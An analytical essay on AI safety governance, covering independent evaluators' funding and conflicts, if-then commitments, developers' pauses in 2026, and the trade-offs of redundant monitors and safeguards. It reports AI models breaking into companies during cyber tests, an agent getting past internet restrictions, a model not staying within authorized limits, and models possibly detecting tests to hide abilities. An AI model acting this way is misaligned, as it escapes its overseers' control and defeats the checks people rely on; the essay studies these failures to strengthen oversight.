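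New funding may make the checks more dependent on AI developers. In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If AI companies' share prices collapsed, both sources could shrink at the same time.

A shared funder has already failed. The FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million to several causes, including AI safety, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that many grants would probably go unpaid.

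An evaluator with several funders is less likely to close, but evaluators that share the same funders can still close together. Suppose an evaluator gets a third of its budget from each of three funders, each funder has an independent 10% chance of withdrawing, and the evaluator closes if two or more do. Its chance of closing is 2.8%, compared with 10% if it relied on one funder. But if four evaluators all split their budgets this way among the same three funders, the chance that all four close together is also 2.8%. They can fail separately only if their lists of funders differ.

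Governments could give their testing institutes multi-year budgets, so that one bad year would not end the work. Foundations could pay for evaluators' basic running costs but supply no more than a third of any evaluator's income. Individual donors could support a group that tests only public models, because it would not need a developer's permission.

A levy could raise much more. A charge of 0.1% of revenue on a developer that takes in $50 billion a year would raise $50 million a year. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are six large developers and technology companies, says it has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations in nearly three years. The law would have to set the levy in advance and require that the money go to a separate fund. Otherwise, developers could threaten to stop paying, or a minister could divert the money.

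### Rules from financial audit

Companies have long chosen and paid the accountants who check their books. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also requires the lead audit partner to be replaced after five years, and limits when a firm can audit a company whose top executives recently worked for the firm on that company's audit.

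By these standards, Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks awkward. Goodfire will help correct unwanted behavior during training, so if it later judged whether the training was safe, it would partly be judging its own work. The problem is milder for Apollo, because much of its joint research with OpenAI involved looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's methods.

Published rules for AI evaluators are at an early stage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Transluce has a public independence policy. A cooling-off period makes evaluators wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed, so they are less likely to soften a report in the hope of an offer.

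The European Union goes further than the United States by generally requiring large companies to change audit firms after ten years, with possible extensions. The evidence for rotation is mixed. Italy has required it since the 1970s, and a study by Mara Cameran and colleagues found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. New auditors had to learn the business, and an AI evaluator would similarly have to learn a developer's code, so frequent rotation could do more harm than good. Replacing one of two evaluators at a time would keep some of the knowledge.

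The evidence is stronger on who chooses and pays the checkers. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories there. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

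Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from randomly assigning auditors alone.

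An engineer can find out whether a pollution auditor lied by measuring a chimney's emissions again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe. A fund could still assign evaluators at random from a qualified list and ask a second team to repeat part of each assessment. This would expose careless work and reduce the pressure to please a client, though both teams might miss the same danger.

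### Institutional strength in depth

The International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the IAEA, extended defense in depth from equipment to organizations in a 2017 report. It called this "institutional strength in depth". Under this approach, a country needs a strong industry, a strong regulator and a well-informed public, and each should have several layers of its own. A power company, for example, has competent staff, internal oversight and reviews by other operators. Regulators from different countries also review each other.

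The idea is a response to failures like the one before the Fukushima accident of 2011. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator, which were separate bodies on paper.

Developers, regulators and independent researchers would each need some testing ability that the others don't control. A developer could hire its own outside evaluator, and the regulator could employ permanent staff who can inspect the developer's systems. Universities or donor-funded groups could examine public models and publish what they find. If all three hired METR or licensed Irregular's tests, they might all be relying on the same technical judgment.

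### Scarce experts and shared knowledge

There may not be enough experts for three separate teams. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on a new model, and few people can build such tests. Stricter rules on past employment could exclude the researchers who understand training best. More evaluators would also give more people access to valuable models. RUSI (2026), a report from a British defense and security think tank, includes a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access.

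Sharing a supplier also helped warnings spread quickly in 2026. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing about Anthropic's break-ins, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all affected labs in late July. If each developer had used a different supplier with its own fault, one company's discovery might not have helped the others so quickly.

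However, clients learned of this sooner than the public did. On 7 August, while Google's case was still secret, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Requiring suppliers to warn a regulator as well as their customers would keep the benefit of sharing without leaving the supplier to decide who learns of a fault.

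Scarcity is a good reason to begin with the kinds of separation that need the fewest extra resources. Two evaluators can share lessons about containment immediately but record their verdicts on a model before seeing each other's. A former employee of a developer can explain its systems to an assessment team without leading the team or signing its report. A regulator with money for only a few testers could have them repeat a random sample of other evaluators' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

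## Can a commitment fire without a fresh decision?

An evaluator's warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. That person is often a chief executive with a launch date or a minister facing an election, and both have reasons to wait for more evidence. A trigger whose condition and response are fixed in advance can still work when everyone in charge would rather carry on.

### The parts of a trigger

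An *if-then commitment* is a promise to have stated protections in place, or to stop, once an AI system reaches a stated capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explains the idea through a detailed example. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

In the example, a model could coach a novice in making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model gave such a person, say, more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer could release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet both conditions should neither release nor keep the model.

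The *measure* here is how well the model coaches a novice, and the *threshold* is the 10% chance. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices would build and release real weapons. Karnofsky describes substitutes that are easier to run, such as harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or biology quizzes. The easier a test is to run, the less it reveals about the 10% chance. Developers can allow for this with a *buffer*, by acting when tests suggest the capability is near.

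The next part is *who measures*. In Karnofsky's account, this is mainly the developer at first, with outside auditors and regulators playing a larger role later. The *required action* is to add the protections or stop. The fifth part is *who may waive* it. Karnofsky would let early voluntary commitments include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival without such a commitment came close to building more capable models. The company would judge whether this had happened.

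Designers can easily forget the last part, *what happens if measurement fails*. Karnofsky accepts that nobody may ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, but his example has no rule for an unclear result. Without such a rule, the developer carries on after an inconclusive test just as it would after a reassuring one.

### From a promise to a default

One way to rank designs is by what happens if everyone does nothing. A statement of intent, such as a promise to slow down if the risks become too great, is the weakest because it names no measure, so nobody can show that the company broke it. An if-then commitment makes a breach visible, but the company can still ignore or rewrite it. A legal duty adds an outside penalty, but an official must notice the breach and decide to act.

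The strongest design is a *default that lapses*, in which permission to continue expires on a fixed date and the developer must stop unless someone renews it. Suppose three bodies oversee AI training, and in a real emergency each independently has a 60% chance of wanting to stop. If stopping requires all three to agree, it happens 21.6% of the time (0.6³). If continuing requires all three to agree, a stop happens 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³), even though the bodies are no more cautious. But if all three rely on the same report and always reach the same view, a stop happens 60% of the time under either rule.

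Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a default of this kind for industrial AI hardware in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A special chip in the hardware would let it run only if three international bodies signed an authorization every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would authorize every device, so the bodies could not shut down one country's machines and leave another's running. Buterin wanted to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. He presented this as a stronger option if liability rules were not enough.

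Renewal can become routine. US national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. By contrast, the US Export-Import Bank lost its authority to make new loans from July to December 2015, because renewal needed both houses of Congress and the president, and they did not agree in time. Buterin's three-signature requirement is more like the bank's case than Carter's, provided that the signing bodies answer to different people and look at different evidence.

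The hardware could also fail. Engineers have proposed building thousands of small circuits into each chip. Each circuit would check for authorization and block essential operations without it, so an attacker could no longer disable the chip's off-switch by breaking one part. But if all the circuits have the same design, one flaw could defeat them all.

### Penalties that start by themselves

A trigger can also impose a penalty for a broken promise. Patell and Guest (2026) examine two ways to do this in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could assure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call both ideas speculative and far outside normal national security policy.

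The first is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the depositor breaks a promise. For example, the United States could keep some of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The deposit has to be large. If a developer could gain $5 billion by breaking a promise, and the third party would detect the breach half the time, a deposit below $10 billion would not deter it. As AI becomes more valuable, a deposit that seems huge today may become trivial. A country with powerful AI might also be able to take its assets back by force.

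The second is *automatic degradation*, in which a violation locks or destroys key assets, perhaps by cutting power to military data centers. A false alarm could be disastrous, but an override to guard against one would also give the violator a way to escape the penalty. Patell and Guest do not resolve this dilemma. They also warn that a country could build new systems without the mechanism.

The "snapback" of United Nations sanctions in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a close real example of a commitment that fires without a fresh decision. Once a participant reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but here a veto could only block the resolution to keep the old ones lifted. Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later,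 though Russia and China disputed their validity. The trigger was only partly automatic, because a government still had to decide to start the process.

Patell and Guest also note that faking a signal and blocking one are different technical problems. A planner could use this difference to separate two AI triggers, one that stops a training run when an alarm arrives and another that stops it when a permission fails to arrive. An attacker would have to suppress the alarm to defeat the first trigger and forge the permission to defeat the second.

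### Trading halts and deficit limits

American stock exchanges have a trigger that works, but the one in the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985, which was supposed to eliminate the federal budget deficit by 1991, failed.

| Part | Stock market trading halt | Gramm–Rudman–Hollings |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close | Forecast of the coming year's deficit |
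| Threshold | 7%, 13% and 20% | A limit that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991 |
| Who measures | Exchanges, from public prices | Government budget officials |
| Required action | A 15-minute halt, or closure for the day at 20% | Automatic spending cuts, with large programs exempt |
| Who may waive it | In practice nobody, because it takes effect at once | Congress, by passing a new law |
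| If measurement fails | Exchanges can stop trading for technical faults too | An optimistic forecast avoids the cuts |

The trading halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Regulators have changed the thresholds several times since the late 1980s, but only between crises.

The deficit trigger did produce $11.7 billion of cuts in 1986. That July the Supreme Court ruled that the official in charge of the cuts could not order them, because Congress had the power to remove him. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the White House budget office, raised the deficit limits and moved the target date for a zero deficit to 1993. The law applied the limits to a forecast made at the start of each year, so officials could meet them with optimistic assumptions and face no penalty when the deficit turned out larger. The 1990 deficit was about $221 billion, against a revised limit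 of $100 billion. When a forecast that summer implied cuts of about $85 billion for the next year, Congress replaced the limits with a different system.

The size of the required action probably mattered most. A 15-minute halt does little harm, and because it applies to every exchange, none loses business to a competitor. Cuts of $85 billion would have hurt millions of voters, and the legislators who would have been blamed had months to change the law. A legal duty therefore ranks above a company's promise only when someone other than the party it binds controls the law.

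### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first detailed set of if-then commitments by an AI developer. In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's capabilities. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each level. Under one numerical threshold, a model would need ASL-3 protections if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. The company also wrote that dangerous models at other companies would not justify Anthropic having dangerous models too.

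The October 2024 revision kept the promise but loosened the rules for measuring how close a model was to a threshold. Reaching the autonomy threshold would now prompt more tests and faster preparation instead of stronger protections. Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It argues that rushed testing was worse than less frequent testing.

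By May 2025, Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic applied this rule that month when it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. But the same two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether the tests were convincing and whether temporary measures could replace the required ones. That month Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle the model.

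Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the general promise to pause. It requires the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. That duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained their risks, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

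Both conditions depend on what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether they apply. Anthropic doesn't have to delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careless. The remaining automatic duties are mostly about disclosure, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests could not establish whether models had passed the thresholds, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to achieve the protections for the highest levels. It also argued that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible.

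These reasons are sincere enough, and some are hard to answer, but they also show how little a voluntary trigger protects against competition, one of the pressures it is supposed to resist. Anthropic made the change before reaching the higher levels, which is better than waiving the rule once it applied. But in February it had already reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Laws based on company frameworks would not have prevented the rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53. That law lets a company change its framework if it publishes a justification.

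### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. As Karnofsky explains, after adding protections, OpenAI could release only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below, so it would have to stop developing any model still rated critical. But the rating depended partly on OpenAI's opinion of its own protections. The April 2025 revision required staff to halt development at critical until OpenAI had specified protections that met the standard for that level.

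OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 tested whether a commitment can take effect without a fresh decision. According to Reuters, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had Critical cyberattack abilities, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organizations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers would get access to the full abilities.

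The Critical finding therefore led to restrictions on Astra's use but did not stop its release. This may be consistent with the 2025 wording, if OpenAI had specified adequate protections by then. If so, the trigger required better protections, as in Karnofsky's example. OpenAI still judged both the danger and whether its response was good enough, so one mistaken belief about its security could have undermined both judgments.

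### Which pauses did a rule require?

The table lists the main pauses and delays that AI developers announced or the press reported between July and September 2026. The last column gives a judgment based on public accounts, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Pause or delay | What led to it | Written threshold or fresh decision |
|---|---|---|
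| OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, 7 August | Possible Critical cyber abilities | Closest to a written threshold |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and concerns about Astra | Mostly a fresh decision |
| Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models' break-ins during tests | Fresh decision |
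| Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Apparently a fresh decision |
| OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, September | An agent got past internet restrictions | Fresh decision |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits | Apparently a fresh decision |

Only the first pause is clearly linked to a capability threshold, and even there OpenAI chose which work to stop. The pauses show that developers sometimes stop when no rule forces them to. Anthropic had already added a sentence to its policy in April confirming that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

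But most of these decisions followed a break-in or escape. A capability threshold should take effect before the model does any damage. The companies also decided themselves when to start again. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and by its own account the incident behind the September pause happened on 20 September. It then promised to resume the paused work only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. METR's assessments at OpenAI, announced in November, may give outsiders some evidence about those safeguards, but OpenAI still decides when to restart.

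### How triggers fail together

A company, a regulator and a treaty might each have a trigger, with different thresholds and different people in charge. If all three rely on one test, they can still fail together. For example, if the test scores 20% of dangerous models too low to reach any of the thresholds, all three triggers miss those models. If one of the triggers were instead based on real incidents, and missed half of dangerous models independently of the test, the share missed by all three would fall to 10%.

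A model that recognizes a test could hide an ability from everyone who uses similar tests. Anthropic warns that future models may be able to detect and manipulate testing, and that AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Repeating the test at a second laboratory would not help much if the model recognizes it there too. Triggers based on the computing power used in training avoid this problem because a model can't hide that amount. However, better algorithms can still produce a dangerous model below the threshold.

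Measures can also run out of range. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. If a company had set a trigger at 40 hours, a regulator at 60 and a treaty at 80, METR's tasks could not have reliably shown whether a model had reached any of the three.

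Anthropic had a similar problem with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, then by the end of a six-month trial the newest models can complete tasks nearly three times as long as the tested model can.

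A good rule for handling failed measurements would help with both problems. For example, a trigger could count as met from the time the evaluator reports that a model is beyond the test's reliable range until someone builds a harder test. Under this rule, all three time-horizon triggers would have taken effect in May, and developers would have a reason to pay for better tests. The rule would not help if a model hid its abilities so well that the result looked normal.

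Escape clauses create another common cause. Suppose five developers make if-then commitments and each has an independent 5% chance of abandoning its own in a given year. All five would abandon them in the same year about once in three million years. Now suppose each commitment has a clause that releases the developer if any competitor races ahead without protections. If every developer that abandons its commitment then races ahead, the chance that all five commitments end in the same year is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

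### Rules that misfire and judgment that gives way

Fixed thresholds can be wrong. Karnofsky expects that some of today's tests and protections could look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning. Anthropic concluded in 2024 that its original autonomy threshold had not justified ASL-3 protections. A trigger can also cause what it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading when the market fell by 5% or 7%, and many observers thought investors sold faster to get out before a halt. The halts ended trading early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

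Leaving the decision to people also carries risks. OpenAI's staff, for example, let an evaluation continue despite an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that stopped the evaluation after any such alert might have prevented the attack, but it would also have caused many unnecessary stops.

The case for automatic rules is stronger than this exchange suggests, because a rule doesn't have to control the whole response. The strongest objections apply to large, lasting actions based on uncertain tests, such as halting a company's research for a year. They are much weaker against a short automatic stop. A three-day hold would delay a 90-day training run by about 3% and give people time to investigate before the model became more capable.

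After a short hold, the company could still restart the run under pressure. To prevent this, the run would need to stay paused by default and resume only if the developer and an outside body both approve. The outside body would need its own evidence and should not depend on the developer for money. If changes to the threshold took 90 days to come into force, the developer could propose one at any time but could not raise the threshold for a model that had just reached it.

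## What does independence cost in coordination and speed?

An outside body that must approve every restart can delay safe work as well as dangerous work. Each added safeguard that can stop work creates another chance of a false halt. How often this happens depends mainly on how many safeguards must agree.

### Who can order a stop

Suppose three monitors watch a company's training runs. Each misses 10% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, independently of the others.

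| Rule for halting a run | Dangers missed | Safe cases halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one monitor can order it | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | About 0.01% |

The two-of-three rule beats a single monitor on both counts. Requiring all three to agree means missing nearly three times as many dangers as a single monitor would.

Choosing between the first two rules depends on how common danger is and what each mistake costs. Letting any one monitor halt a run is better when

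share of runs that are dangerous × 2.7% × cost of a missed danger > share that are safe × 13.5% × cost of a false halt.

If one run in 100 is dangerous, a missed danger must be about 500 times as harmful as a false halt. A catastrophe is easily that much worse than a three-day pause, but a minor security lapse may not be that much worse than a month's halt.

False halts also reduce trust. If one run in 100 is dangerous, about 93% of halts under the any-one rule would be false, compared with 42% under the two-of-three rule. After a dozen false halts, staff may not take the next halt seriously, and managers will want to abolish the power to order halts.

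A shared blind spot weakens the case for the any-one rule. Suppose 2% of dangers are invisible to all three monitors, although each still misses 10% overall. The any-one rule then misses 2.1% of dangers instead of 0.1%, while the two-of-three rule misses 3.9%. If the false alarms remain independent, the company has as many false halts as before but much less protection.

Someone could also abuse a power to halt. In Poland's old parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel all the laws it had passed. Foreign governments bribed deputies to do this, and only one session passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. A company that secretly controlled one of three AI monitors could similarly delay its competitors.

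### Overlap in government

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlapping government agencies, which reformers have often treated as waste. The paper begins with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot used other features of the plane to compensate. Landau thought government needed similar reserves.

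He also argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organization with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors. If only one office estimates a risk, a wrong estimate looks just like a right one. When a second office also estimates it, a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, and somebody can find out which. Duplicate work therefore has some value even when both offices usually reach the same answer.

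*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover two kinds of mistake. NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle, or it could ground a safe one. In a *series* structure every unit must approve a launch, while in a *parallel* structure one unit's approval is enough. Given the error rates of the three monitors, NASA would launch 0.1% of unsafe shuttles and ground 14.3% of safe ones under a series structure. Under a parallel structure, it would launch 27.1% of unsafe shuttles but ground almost no safe ones. Adding units to either structure therefore makes one kind of mistake less likely and the other more likely.

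Safeguards that are independent on paper may also not be independent in practice. The night before Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch, in which all seven astronauts died. Thiokol's approval was supposed to be a separate check, but it failed under pressure from NASA, its customer.

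### When extra protection backfires

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned of three ways that adding guards could make the plants less secure.

An added part can cause a failure that disables everything. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the plane, even though the other engines still work. Suppose a plane can fly on one engine, and each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on a flight and a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the plane. With two engines, the plane crashes about once in 48,000 flights. With four, it crashes about once in 25,000. Each added guard is likewise a possible accomplice for terrorists. India Together reports that at the Fermi reactor in the United States, part of a device meant to catch a melting core broke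 away and blocked the coolant, causing a near meltdown.

People may also relax because they think someone else is watching, which Sagan calls *social shirking*. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Each pilot had assumed the other had identified the helicopters. *Redundancy As A Design Principle and An Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) draws the lesson that technically independent measures can still be connected through the people who operate them.

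Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects the same problem in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but it apparently had switches installed upside down. This is weaker evidence than the helicopter case, since nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found the mistake.

Sagan's third problem is *overcompensation*, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Challenger's booster joints had two rubber seals, and when Thiokol recommended launching, it said the second would seal the joint if the first did not, but the cold affected both. Norman's example of drivers who go faster once they have seat belts is doubtful, because Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths and had no significant effect on how carefully people drove. An AI developer may treat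 each new safeguard as a reason to release a riskier model. If a classifier halved the chance that misuse succeeded but the new model doubled the harm each success could do, the expected harm to the public would stay the same.

These cases show that the three problems occur, but not how large they are. Sagan's illustration of shirking assumes that a single guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) points out that no public data supported this figure and tries other assumptions. The table gives the resulting effectiveness of the whole force.

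| Effect of each added guard on the others | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each loses 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Each keeps 85% of their effectiveness | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Each keeps 95% of their effectiveness | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The force collapses only under the first assumption. Bunn finds that assumption less plausible than the others, because many facilities employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't expect a collapse. A larger force can also require two people to be present for every sensitive task, and a single traitor does less damage among 20 guards than among five. But he adds other reasons for caution, such as rushed background checks and guards tired from working longer hours.

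The computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supports part of Sagan's argument. In an earlier version, Ghaffarzadegan found that only infiltration made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse, while overcompensation did not backfire by itself. The model assumed that managers could supervise only a fixed number of guards. When that number grew too, security recovered. This suggests that a planner who adds evaluators should also fund their vetting, though the simulation used assumed values rather than data from real plants.

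Yellman (2006) argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that Sagan overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. That is probably right for the first few safeguards. Adding a second guard improves security under all three assumptions in the table. The danger comes with later guards, which each add little protection but still need supervision.

### The daily costs of keeping teams apart

Separate teams repeat each other's work, as American hospitals long did when each had its own ethics board review the same medical study. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that getting approval for a low-risk study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. One board exempted the study from review and another rejected it as too dangerous. If every board had held a veto over the whole project, it would never have started. Since 2018 the National Institutes of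 Health has required most studies it funds at several American sites to use a single board.

Barriers between teams can also block a warning. In August 2001 an FBI agent on a criminal case asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected terrorist. Colleagues refused because the search was an intelligence investigation, which they believed the rules required them to keep separate from criminal ones. Al-Mihdhar helped hijack one of the planes on 11 September. The commission that investigated the attacks found that everyone involved had been confused about the rules, which would have allowed the agent to help. A team that tests AI models could make the same mistake by thinking independence forbids it from warning another team about a fault.

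Sharing information more widely makes it easier to leak or steal. After 2001 the US government made diplomatic cables available to more officials on a military network, and in 2010 an army analyst, Chelsea Manning, gave about 250,000 of them to WikiLeaks. If three evaluators each had their own copy of an unreleased model, thieves would have three more places to steal it from. The evaluators could all work at one secure site instead, but an intruder there could then interfere with all three assessments.

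Norman adds that the most dedicated workers may bypass safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open locked doors or writing down complicated passwords. An AI researcher who needs five approvals for a small experiment might run it on a computer that nobody monitors. Adding a check can therefore weaken an existing one, even if both work as designed when people use them.

More safeguards also make a system harder to understand. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that redundancy can defeat its own purpose by adding complexity. For example, if a classifier blocks a harmful request, a later monitor may never see the request or learn that someone is attacking the model.

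### The case for one strong safeguard

Money spent on a fourth safeguard can't be spent improving the first. Oscar Delaney (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that spreading a budget this way can be a mistake, especially against a capable adversary. A company can't stop a government's best hackers by installing more ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs. In a simple model, an attacker beats every safeguard whose strength is below the attacker's skill. An attacker with skill 7 would get past ten safeguards of strength 5 but not past one of strength 8.

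The case against splitting money is stronger when budgets are small, because a half-staffed team may achieve much less than half as much as a full one. Suppose $12 million can pay for either one evaluator that misses 2% of dangers or three that each miss 30%. Even if the three are independent, 2.7% of dangers would get past all of them, so the single evaluator is better. If each of the three missed only 20%, 0.8% would get past all of them, and splitting the money would be better. But if each still missed 20% overall and 2% of dangers were undetectable by any of the three, about 2.6% would get through, and the single evaluator would again be better.

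Delaney applies this to *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe. For an AI far more capable than people, he would rather have one strong argument that others can check step by step than several vaguer ones. He also worries that researchers will build many small safeguards because the main problem, making such an AI want what people want, seems too hard.

A reader objects in the comments that safety engineers add barriers because even a very good barrier can fail, not because they prefer weak ones. Delaney replies that limited resources still force a choice. He also accepts in the essay that strong arguments are rare and might contain an unnoticed flaw.

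The chance that a safety argument is wrong can matter more than the failure rate it calculates. Suppose a safety case gives a one-in-a-million chance of failure, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the system fails 10% of the time. The overall chance of failure is then about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the possible flaw in the argument. A second safeguard that fails 30% of the time, independently of the flaw, would reduce this to 0.03%. Doubling the effort on the original calculation would barely reduce the risk unless it made the flaw less likely.

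The case for layers is stronger against large numbers of ordinary attackers. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn 2019), a mathematical study from the RAND Corporation, finds that the number of safeguards a defender needs grows more slowly than the number of attackers. If each independent safeguard lets through one attack in ten, one more safeguard offsets a tenfold increase in attacks. Attackers can also fail together, because a safeguard that detects a trick stops everyone who copies it.

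An AI developer faces both kinds of adversary. It could sensibly put most of its security budget into one very strong barrier around the model itself and use several cheaper safeguards against ordinary misuse. It would still need a safeguard outside the strong barrier, such as a way to revoke access to important computers, in case the barrier fails.

### One authority or several

Governments face a similar choice between one international body and many. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare the two using the history of trade and environmental agreements. Separate bodies each need a secretariat and scarce technical experts, and small countries and charities can't afford to attend every meeting.

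Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, so the protocol made the goals of climate treaties harder to meet. Countries took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

A single large agreement can take years to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties was not the only cause of the delay. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect.

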